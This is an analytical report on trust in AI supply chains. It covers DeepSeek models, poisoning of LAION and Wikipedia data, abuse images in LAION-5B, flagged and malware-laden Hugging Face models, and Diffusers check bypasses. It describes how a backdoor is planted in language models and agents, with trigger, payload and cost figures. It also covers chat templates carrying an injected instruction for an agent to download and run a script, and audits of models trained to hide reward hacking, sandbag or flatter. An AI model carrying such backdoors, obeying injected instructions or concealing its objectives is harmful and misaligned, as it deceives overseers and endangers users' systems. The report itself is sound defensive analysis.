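Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) therefore proposes that governments test every model, wherever it comes from, and allow it on the market if it passes. Testing would address hijacking and jailbreaking better than a ban by country, but it would not settle the question of intent, since a model with a secret trigger could pass.

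Hartford suggests that users load the weights, monitor the network and confirm that the model sends nothing. He is right that weights alone cannot transmit data, but a backdoored model running as an agent with internet access could use its tools to send files to an attacker. A backdoored coding assistant could cause harm even without a connection, by writing a vulnerability into a program that someone else later puts online.

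### If DeepSeek is the adversary

A defender who takes DeepSeek itself as the adversary has to assume that it could Make Arbitrary Changes to the training data and the weights before release. A hash or signature does not reduce this, and neither do CAISI's tests. What the defender can limit is DeepSeek's power after the release:

| How the firm uses the model | DeepSeek's power over the weights | DeepSeek's power over prompts and answers |
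|---|---|---|
| Through DeepSeek's app or API | Make Arbitrary Changes at any time | Inspect the prompts and Make Arbitrary Changes to the answers |
| On a trusted company's servers, with a pinned version | Make Arbitrary Changes before release, none afterwards | Influence the answers through the weights |
| Offline on its own machines, with a pinned version in a weights-only format and loading code from a standard library | The same | The same |
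| As an agent with internet access, on its own machines | The same | Influence the answers, and Inspect anything that the agent can read and send out |
| Through another producer's model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Influence | Influence the answers through the weights |

The last row is a concern because a firm that avoids DeepSeek's name could still be using a model trained on its models' output. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Llama on R1's answers, and found similar and often more extreme effects.

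Each new DeepSeek release has to be judged afresh for whether it can be trusted. If the model summarises documents offline, the remaining risk is mostly misleading summaries. If it writes code for a payment system, the firm should review that code as carefully as it would review code from a stranger.

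## LAION, a widely used dataset whose contents could be changed

DeepSeek released its models' weights but not their training data. LAION, a non-profit research network, publishes training data for anyone to use. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes its best-known dataset, which has 5.85 billion images with captions. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of it, and Google used an earlier dataset, LAION-400M, to train its Imagen model.

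Anyone with $60 could have replaced about 40,000 of the images in LAION-400M, and LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION had these problems despite having all three kinds of evidence in its favour. The producer was known, it published the source of every image, and many developers used its data.

### A dataset made of web addresses

LAION distributes a list with one row per image, because distributing the images would take up several hundred terabytes and raise copyright problems. Each row gives the image's web address, caption, size and some automatic scores, such as how likely the image is to be pornographic. To get the images, a developer runs a program that visits each address and saves whatever image it finds there.

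LAION built the list in three steps:

1. Its software searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for images with alt text (the description that screen readers read aloud to blind users).
2. It downloaded each image and used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well the image matched its text.
3. It discarded the pairs that matched poorly, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion.

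Nobody looked at most of the images in LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged this, warned that the dataset was "not a finished data product", and recommended it only for academic research.

LAION filtered the images that were online when it built its list of image addresses. A developer who downloads the dataset a year later visits the same addresses, but the websites' owners may have changed the images since.

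### Buying lapsed domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could exploit this delay through *split-view poisoning*. Website owners rent their domain names and lose them if they stop paying. Suppose a gardening site with 2,000 pictures of roses closes down. An attacker can register its old name and put different images at the same addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's images with the original captions about roses. The attacker can't edit the captions or add rows to the list.

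In 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets to see which had lapsed and were for sale. Four of the results were:

| Dataset | Images on lapsed domains | Share that an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M (2021) | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| English part of LAION-5B (2022) | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| PubFig, a collection of celebrities' faces (2010) | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |

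At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have taken control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

The attack works only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, answering each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. This is probably an underestimate, because they counted only computers that requested at least 90% of a dataset's images hosted on the purchased domains.

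They also tested whether so few images could do any harm. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP-style model. In one version of the attack, the model misclassified an image of the attacker's choice 60% of the time. In another, the attacker got a chosen image labelled as unsafe for work more than 90% of the time. The attacker needs images whose existing captions suit the purpose, so the researchers budgeted $1,000 for domains instead of $60.

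Nobody is known to have carried out this attack. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one in an older Google dataset, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could easily have missed a small attack, because about 183 million of the dataset's images had changed by August 2022 and the researchers examined only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved.

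In Intel's terms, the new owner of a lapsed domain can Make Limited Changes to the dataset and can Inspect the rest of it, because the list is public. This is more than the Contribute capability that a backdoor requires.

### What hashes prevent and what they discard

Carlini and colleagues proposed that the curator publish a hash of every image, so that the downloading program can discard any image that no longer matches. LAION-5B already came with hashes, but LAION had computed them from the web address and caption, so they did not change when somebody replaced the image. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION's, gained hashes of the images themselves. The researchers also added an option to check these hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded.

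PubFig and another face dataset had included image hashes for years, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could check the hashes.

The check also throws away many harmless images. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, and either changes the hash even though a person would see no difference. Carlini and colleagues had a complete copy of Google's Conceptual Captions dataset from 2018, and they compared it with what was online in 2023:

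| | Images |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |

A developer who insisted on matching hashes would discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online, though there may be no attacks among them. Losing so much data gives developers a reason to turn the check off. They could keep more images by using a *perceptual hash*, which is meant to stay the same when an image changes only slightly. But attackers can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

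The image hashes also cannot reveal changes made before LAION computed them. LAION (2024) says it did so in March 2023, in response to the poisoning research, but LAION-400M had been public since 2021. If an attacker had replaced an image before then, LAION would have hashed the replacement, and the check would now accept the replacement and reject the original.

Hashes provide even less protection when the attack happens before the curator's first copy. Many text datasets include Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month. Wikipedia copies the articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could estimate to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but an attacker could insert a false passage just before the article was copied, and the snapshot would keep it permanently. Everyone who downloaded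 the snapshot would get the same poisoned text, with a matching hash.

The researchers estimated that attackers could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they expected bans and limits on editing to prevent an attack on that scale. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order, or by waiting a day and applying moderators' corrections before publishing the copies.

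### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

On 20 December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a study by its chief technologist. It reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

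Thiel's team checked the images without viewing them by sending their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with a database of known abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where it could. About 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked, so developers who had downloaded the dataset earlier had probably received more of the abusive images.

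LAION's software collected the images from the open web and its filters missed them, so no attacker needed to break into LAION. LAION (2023) described those filters as "rigorous". In an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said that some of LAION's search terms made little sense, and that a child-safety organisation could have helped it remove every image already known to the authorities.

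LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December, the day before the study came out, but it could not recall other people's copies or the models that developers had already trained on them. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, with one day's notice, although Stanford had been working on the study for months.

Thiel pointed out that if LAION published a new version with only the illegal links removed, anyone could compare it with the old version and get a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other rows, which hid the illegal links among harmless ones.

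LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, with about 5.5 billion rows. Child-protection organisations had supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and web addresses. LAION compared these, and further hashes from Thiel, with the hashes it had computed to guard against poisoning. It removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners. It also argues that this figure refutes estimates of many thousands, but that goes too far, because an exact hash misses any image that a website has resized or recompressed, and a list of known images cannot include ones that nobody has identified. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes, but LAION found only 1,714 matches for them and does not explain the difference. Thiel guessed, from what he called a gut feeling, that the true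 number could be two to five times what he had found.

### What wide use revealed

LAION-5B was public for more than a year before Stanford's study, and the rarity of the images explains part of the delay. The dataset had 3,226 suspected images among 5.85 billion, so a developer who looked at 10,000 random images would have had about a 0.55% chance of seeing at least one. For a 50% chance, they would have needed to look at roughly 1.26 million.

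Many users together would have been much more likely than one user to find an abuse image. If a thousand developers had each looked at 10,000 random images, the chance that at least one saw an abuse image would have been over 99%. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had in fact been flagging some of the images in online forums since April. 404 Media found that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such images in public chats as early as 2021. One message from LAION's chat server, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, gives "no guarantee" that LAION's filters had caught everything.

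Sightings of abuse images did not lead to a systematic check, partly because of the law. Thiel explained that people may not legally search for such images and must report any they find, so the evidence remained anecdotal. His study began only after an outside party failed to get anyone else to act and brought its concerns to Stanford.

Some large users did inspect the data. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) report in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that Google audited a LAION dataset and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen to the public, but other developers kept using LAION's data.

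Adoption was therefore a poor substitute for inspection, even for images that anyone would recognise as wrong. It would be even less reliable for poisoned images, which an attacker can make look ordinary. A defender who cites wide use should be able to say who examined the dataset, what they looked for, and what the producer did about the results.

LAION deserves some credit, however, for publishing its list, because Thiel could not have done the study without it. He suspected that other image generators had similar problems in training data that outsiders could not check.

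### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

LAION's case concerns images, but developers of language models also collect their text from the open web. The experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in October 2025. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. The largest model had 13 billion weights and trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion in total:

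420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up a larger share of the smaller models' training data:

| Model's weights | Tokens in its training data | Share that was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked about equally well in every row. Poisoning the largest model at the 0.1% rate used in earlier experiments would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of this length, about 600 times as many as this attack used.

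Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, on poisoned examples that taught it to obey harmful requests if a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

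The experiment is limited evidence about commercial models. Its payload was mild (gibberish), and the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a laboratory's filters. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Hu and colleagues, whose backdoors survived such training in October 2026, also chose a more harmful payload. They trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text each, then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a program from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without changing the model.

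Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the malicious command. Others read like ordinary technical notes and stated that the command belonged with the trigger. The notes worked better in most cases, and they would probably be harder to filter out because they don't follow a fixed format.

The choice of trigger mattered a great deal. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the computers of a company that the attacker wanted to target. The results for the technical notes, with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, were:

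| Model's weights | Rare punctuation | File path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted a success if it produced the malicious command at least once. The 92.7% success rate could therefore come from a chance of success as low as about 8% on each attempt. Even that rate is serious because an agent on a company's computers might encounter the trigger many times a day.

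This experiment extends the 2025 result more than it replicates it. It used 100 million tokens of poisoned text, over 200 times as much as the 250 documents in the earlier study. The attack on the largest model still sometimes worked with about 500,000 poisoned tokens, or 0.0005% of the data. That is close to the earlier study's 420,000 tokens, but the result comes from a single training run. All three models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data.

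An attacker could plausibly place 250 documents. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia articles, and even a small fraction of those would be far more than 250.

### What official guidance asks of data suppliers

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The voluntary guidance advises organisations to take data from reliable sources, track where it came from, check it with hashes and sign each approved revision. It specifically discusses split-view poisoning, and recommends that curators attach a hash to the raw data behind each address and that users discard any data that fails the check. It also suggests that customers require suppliers to certify that their data contains no known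 compromised material.

If LAION had followed this advice from the start, buying a lapsed domain would not have worked against anyone who checked the hashes. But if someone had published a poisoned image before LAION collected it, the dataset would still have included that image, with a correct hash. The suggested certificate would not help either, because it covers only known problems. The guidance can therefore reduce what an attacker can do from Make Limited Changes to Contribute, but it can't remove Contribute from a dataset collected on the open web.

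The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, but not dataset curators like LAION, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, providers name the large public datasets they used and describe data from other sources, such as licensed or user data. For text and images they collected from the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though smaller companies may list fewer.

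Such a summary would not let a user rule out Contribute. An attacker's website could be among the 90% of domains that the provider does not have to list, and even a listed domain may carry material from strangers, as Wikipedia does. LAION published far more than the Act requires, since its list gives the address of every image. This did not keep attackers out, and they could have used the list to find which domains to buy.

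The summary is more useful for confirming a risk. If a provider names LAION-5B or says it crawled the web, the user knows that strangers could contribute to the data. As with a bill of materials, users can search the summaries for a dataset that turns out to be poisoned. If a provider reports using only licensed data, the user has some reason to rule out contributions from strangers, but must trust the summary and the companies that sold the data.

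Voluntary documentation standards have similar limits. *Datasheets for Datasets*, an influential proposal by Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for curators about why and how they collected their data. LAION answered questions of this kind for LAION-5B and acknowledged that the dataset contained sexually explicit and racist material. The answers were honest, but they described a general risk and did not identify the dangerous images.

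Besides hashes and signatures, RAND's *Data Provenance* mentions scoring a source by its citations and its authors' institutions. LAION-5B would have scored well, because its authors included researchers at leading universities in Germany and the United States and its paper won an award at NeurIPS, a major AI conference.

### What a defender may assume about web-collected data

For a model trained on LAION-5B, a stranger's power depends on how the model's producer downloaded the images:

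| How the producer got the images | A stranger's power over the training data | A stranger's power over the model |
|---|---|---|
| From the list, without checking image hashes | Make Limited Changes until the download, by buying lapsed domains | Influence |
| From the list, checking LAION's hashes of March 2023 | Make Limited Changes before March 2023, none afterwards | Influence |
| The producer doesn't say | Make Limited Changes | Influence |

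If a curator had hashed each image when first collecting it, and the producer had checked those hashes, strangers could only Contribute. A defender should assume that strangers can at least Contribute to the training data of a language model trained on text from the open web. Re-LAION-5B removes known links to abuse images, but using it doesn't change any row of the table because LAION did not search for poison.

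A producer that used only photographs it had commissioned would know the identity of everyone who contributed to its dataset.

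## Flagged models that developers go on using

Developers used LAION's images for more than a year before anyone checked them systematically. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied models that a scanner had examined and publicly flagged, and found thousands of them still named in public code. A model's popularity therefore may not show that it is safe, even if one of its many users has examined it.

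The flags come from Insights DB, a database in which the security company Protect AI collects scans of Hugging Face models. In January 2026 it listed 16,977 models with at least one of three problems: a file that could run code when opened, a backdoor built into the model's structure, or an unsafe operation that could run while the model produces output.

### Where the flagged models turned up

Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for each model's exact name and noted which matching projects also published software packages. On Hugging Face, they searched the code of public applications and read the tags where uploaders declare the model they started from.

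| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 projects |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

These counts are rough. They may include models that a program names but never loads, and they leave out private code and any program that assembles the name as it runs. The model with the most mentions, 976, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

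It is also unclear whether developers ignored the warnings or never saw them. The study has no comparison group of unflagged models, so readers can't tell whether 22.1% is high or low. It does not separate projects that adopted a model before it was flagged from those that adopted it afterwards.

### How the code loads them

Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, leaving out test files. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same marker word and converted each file into a graph of how values and decisions flow through the program. Their software searched these graphs for the structures that recurred most often around the marker. After merging duplicates, they had 195 patterns in four groups:

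- The program passes the model's name straight to a loading function.
- It stores the name in a variable first.
- It passes the name through a function that the developer wrote.
- It loads the model only if some condition holds.

The conditions in the last group were practical ones, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. None of the 195 patterns included a check of the model's origin or hash.

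This finding is a little weaker than it sounds. The software kept only the 50 most common structures for each programming library, so it could have missed a careful minority, and a firm may vet a model by hand before its name appears in any code. The researchers also removed almost all text values except model names, so if a developer had pinned a model by putting a commit hash in the loading call, the hash would probably be missing from the graph.

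For 289 of the models, the team compared the flagged problem with the way the code loaded the file. They judged 553 of the 554 relevant loading calls unsafe. In 272 cases the function had no safeguard to set, and in 261 the developer had omitted or turned off an available one. Omitting a safeguard is dangerous only if the library's default is unsafe, and defaults can change between versions. The conference's reviewers added that the rules for judging a call unsafe resemble the rules that flagged the models, and that the paper has no evidence that anyone could exploit these calls.

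### A sentiment classifier with 655,000 downloads

The paper's main example is a model by the user lxyuan that classifies text as positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and developers mention it more than any other flagged model except test models. Insights DB lists it because one of its files uses pickle and could run code when opened.

The model's name appears in 449 GitHub projects, including the established tools Spark NLP and Activepieces. Five projects publish container images that include it, and 82 applications on Hugging Face use it. Other people have fine-tuned it into 24 new models. Only four of these have moved to Safetensors, a format that stores only weights. Several of the others have triggered pickle warnings, but most had not been scanned.

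None of this shows that the classifier is malicious. The paper reports no harm to anyone who used it, and the flags are broad enough to include Hugging Face's own test model and YOLO11, which Ultralytics published itself. Nguyen and colleagues refer to "confirmed malicious artifacts" in their results, which is inconsistent with their ethics statement, where they treat flags as risk indicators that do not prove malice.

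A firm that wants this classifier can open the pickle file once on an isolated machine, save the weights in Safetensors and use only the new file. That removes the risk of code running when the model is loaded, whether or not the flag was right, but it would not remove a backdoor from the weights.

### How often scanners are wrong

Scanners often flag files whose makers meant no harm. In February 2024, for example, researchers at JFrog disclosed about a hundred models with malicious code. Ars Technica (2024) reported that only 10 of them were "truly malicious" and that most of the rest seemed to be demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

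Scanners also miss real attacks. In a case that heise online's *Hugging Face* describes, the hub failed to flag two models that carried malicious code. The article gives scan results for one of them. Protect AI's scanner and the antivirus program ClamAV found nothing wrong, and a third tool, Picklescan, apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle. ReversingLabs gives two reasons why Picklescan fails. It searches for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can use one that is not listed. It also could not properly scan damaged pickle files, which can still be harmful because Python carries out a pickle's instructions in order and runs any malicious ones near the start before it reaches the damage.

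Even a correct flag may not stop downloads. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) analysed a model that Hugging Face had marked as unsafe. Opening the model's files ran commands that read sensitive data and contacted outside servers. Anyone could still download the model at the time of the report.

A flag is therefore a reason to inspect a file, and a clean scan is only weak evidence that the file is safe. Hundreds of projects used the classifier with no visible sign that their developers had inspected it, which is the more important result for judging adoption.

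### How developers choose a model

Interviews suggest that practitioners care about where a model came from. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (Jiang et al., 2023) lists provenance, reproducibility and portability among the attributes that make a model useful to practitioners. But its participants came from the users who had uploaded the most models, and each had contributed between 4 and 2,500. Such experienced users probably vet models more carefully than a typical user does.

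Popularity seems to affect the choice of a model more than maintenance and quality do, according to a claim that Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found when reviewing earlier research for *What do we know about Hugging Face?* In their own measurements of the hub, more popular models had more descendants, and the 1,000 most popular models had much better documentation than the 1,000 least popular.

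*Learning From the Best* (2026) found much the same in a larger sample of 66,909 models. The most popular 10% had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code than the least popular 80%. Good documentation may attract users, or popular producers may write more of it. A long model card is not evidence of safety, because attackers can copy one, as those behind the fake OpenAI model did.

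A model's popularity is an unreliable guide to its performance, even though users can test performance themselves. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) describes a sentiment classifier that ranked 12th for downloads but 266th for performance on one test dataset. If users do not reliably abandon a model that performs poorly, they are unlikely to abandon one with a fault they cannot see.

At best, a small group of models have enough adoption history to judge. *PTMPicker* (2025) collected 543,949 models from Hugging Face, of which fewer than half (253,561) had any text in their model cards. About a third of those with text had no downloads in the previous month, and only 5,069, or 2%, had at least 2,000.

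### Two models that turned harmful after upload

Even for popular models, a history of use covers only the files that people used. On 26 November 2026, as part of the security project Malspark, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts. All five were GGUF files, which carry their own chat templates.

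An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of them. At the end of each file, after the weights, it had hidden a Windows program that steals passwords and spies on the user. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts that the file's header points to, so the hidden program stayed inert and the models worked normally. The attack then needed a second piece:

| Date in November | What happened |
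|---|---|
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads the two models with the hidden program and a harmless chat template |
| 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates, and Malspark's scan takes place |
| 27 | Malspark publishes its findings |
| By 29 | Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories |

The new template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

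The other account, timdedid, used a fake system instruction in its three models rather than a hidden program. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added the instruction, which told an AI agent to download and run a script. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that this works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run commands. What the script did is unknown because Malspark could not obtain a copy.

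The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) lists 1,488 and 458 downloads for the two Mir2k models and 482 for the other three combined. Malspark's headline counts downloads as victims, but its own text contradicts this, because one person can download a file several times and loading a Mir2k model infected nobody. The number of infected computers is unknown.

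Accounts also differ on what early users received. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, reports 2,807 downloads by the time of the takedown and writes that the files were completely clean at first. Malspark's analysis does not support the claim that they were clean, since people who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the trigger.

In either case, the download count on each page covered both versions. Someone who visited on 26 November would have seen a count of downloads by earlier users, none of whom had run the new template.

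### What the scan could detect

Malspark's tool looks for suspicious chat templates and for data in places that a program running the model would never read. It doesn't run the model itself, which helps explain how one researcher could cover the whole hub. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the GGUF part alone comprises 226,310 repositories and 2.56 petabytes.

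Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 655,000, or one in 45,000 if only GGUF repositories count. Neither figure measures the share of models that are compromised, because the tool does not examine how the weights make a model behave and so would not detect a backdoor trained into them. Düzgün also cites earlier research that hid malware inside the weights themselves. A tool that cleans a file without changing its weights would not remove that malware.

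The results also depended on the date of the scan. A day earlier, it could have found the hidden programs at the end of the Mir2k files, but it would have found nothing wrong with their templates. The actual results would not include an attacker who changed a template on 27 November.

Users who check only a model's page can miss a malicious template in its file. Pillar Security (2025) warned that an attacker can make Hugging Face display a clean template while the file that users download contains a malicious one. Pillar reported this in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models. According to Pillar, the platforms did not consider it a vulnerability in their products and left users to vet models.

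### Pinning a version

A program that downloads a model from Hugging Face by name normally gets the latest commit. A developer can pin the model by adding a particular commit's hash to the request, and the program will then get that commit even after newer ones are added. The developer should use the full hash rather than a branch name or a label such as "v1.0", because the owner can move those to different files.

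A commit's hash identifies the version the hub should deliver. If the firm also records the SHA-256 hash of each file, it can check the file it receives, even if that file later comes from somewhere else. KIberblick used such a hash to find a malicious copy on Ollama, another service for distributing models. One of timdedid's files was still available there on 29 November under a different name, with 173 downloads, and its hash matched the one Malspark had published.

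A developer who pinned the 24 November version of a Mir2k model would never have received the malicious template, but would have kept a file with a password stealer in it. KIberblick therefore recommends pinning only versions that somebody has checked, distributing exactly those files within the organisation, and checking each new version before switching to it.

Pinning also sets the date from which a defender should count a model's history. If a three-year-old repository received its latest commit yesterday, the files changed in that commit have one day of history. Unchanged files keep their earlier history, and a defender can identify them by comparing file hashes with the previous commit.

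A program pinned to one version of a model does not receive later corrections. A developer who pinned a version with a faulty template keeps the fault until they switch to another version, so someone has to watch for security notices about the pinned one.

### Changes between the check and the load

A model can change while a program is loading it. In July 2026 the security company Zafran disclosed three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and audio. The flaws let a repository run its own code through Diffusers even when trust_remote_code is off.

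As The Hacker News explains, the library loaded a model in two requests. It first fetched the configuration and checked it for custom code, then fetched the files it would run without repeating the check. An attacker could therefore get code past the check by replacing a harmless configuration between the two requests.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* puts the gap at about 0.3 seconds, and it exists only the first time a computer downloads a model. An attacker is unlikely to hit it for a particular user, but popularity improves the odds. Suppose a repository gets *n* first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, all with the vulnerable version. When the attacker switches to the malicious configuration, the expected number of downloads caught in the gap is:

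*n* × 0.3 / 86,400

The attacker would need about 2,900 switches to catch one user at 100 downloads a day, or about 29 at 10,000 downloads a day. The attacker would have to switch back quickly each time, because anyone who began a download in the meantime would see the library reject the custom code.

Another flaw required no timing. When the user had not asked for a custom pipeline, a bug made the library look for a file called None.py, which the check did not cover. An attacker only had to name a malicious program None.py. A variant of the remaining flaw bypassed the check when a user loaded a copy already on their disk.

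Pinning a commit should prevent the attack that depends on timing, because both requests then fetch the same files. It would not have helped against None.py if the pinned commit already contained it. Hugging Face fixed all three flaws in version 0.38.0, released in May 2026, by moving the check to when the library loads the code.

Wide use also did not expose a flaw in the Diffusers library. Developers downloaded it more than 8 million times in July 2026, yet it was two specialists who reported that its safeguard could fail.

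### What popularity adds and what it costs

Adoption is still some reason to trust a model, because more users mean more chances that somebody notices a visible fault, such as a strange command at the top of every answer. Finding a backdoor with a secret trigger takes expert study.

When thousands of organisations hold the same files of a popular version that stays fixed, a firm that suspects its copy has been altered can also compare hashes with any of them, and one published hash is enough to warn them all of a problem. A rarely used conversion by an unknown volunteer offers neither benefit.

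However, popular names also attract attackers. Before its attack, Mir2k created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected to be released, such as Qwen4-27B, presumably to wait for demand. An attacker can also inflate a download count, as probably happened with the fake OpenAI model, so the count may not reflect any use.

A fault in a popular model can also spread widely and may persist after a fix is available. Twenty of the 24 models derived from the sentiment classifier still use the old format, although a safer one is available.

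Whether concentration on a few models is good therefore depends on who is asking. In an invented example, a million firms could all use one popular model with a 0.1% chance of a serious fault, or divide themselves among a thousand obscure models with a 1% chance each:

| | One popular model | A thousand obscure models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each firm | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected number of firms affected | 1,000 | 10,000 |
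| Firms affected by a single fault | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Each firm is better off with the popular model, but a government or an insurer might still worry more about it, because a fault in it would affect every firm at once.

### What a defender may assume about a widely used model

For a model whose main evidence is its popularity, the assumptions depend on whether the history covers the defender's own files:

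| What the defender knows | What an adversary could still have done |
|---|---|
| The repository has many downloads or likes | Make Arbitrary Changes |
| The repository has been popular for years, and the program loads the latest version | Make Arbitrary Changes, because the latest version may be new |
| The files match a version that many people have run for a year without reporting harm | Make Limited Changes, because ordinary users would probably have noticed blatant ones |
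| The same, and the weights are in a format that cannot run code | Make Limited Changes to the weights, the chat template or the training data |

The third row is a judgement about what users would have noticed and reported, which requires real users rather than a high count. The Mir2k files would not have qualified, since the version with the malicious template was at most three days old when Hugging Face disabled it.

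## Whether expert study finds a planted backdoor

Unlike ordinary users, specialists study popular open models closely, and some deliberately look for hidden behaviour. One could argue that they would have found a backdoor by now in a model as well known as Llama.

To test whether expert study finds backdoors, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and measure how often other people or programs find it. They cannot measure this rate on released models, because nobody knows how many undiscovered backdoors those models contain.

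### Blind audits

In a *blind audit*, a team investigates a model without knowing what its makers have hidden in it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025. They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams investigating the model found the objective.

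Experts can therefore find at least some things that a model's makers have trained it to hide. But four teams are too few to give a success rate. If every team had the same chance, three successes out of four would be consistent with any chance from about 19% to 99%. In another audit that year, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could use the models but not look inside them failed to identify which ones were deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities.

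Audits by people are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot investigate the same model again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained versions of the 70-billion-weight model Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions always flattered the user, for example, and others quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess to it, which produced 56 models.

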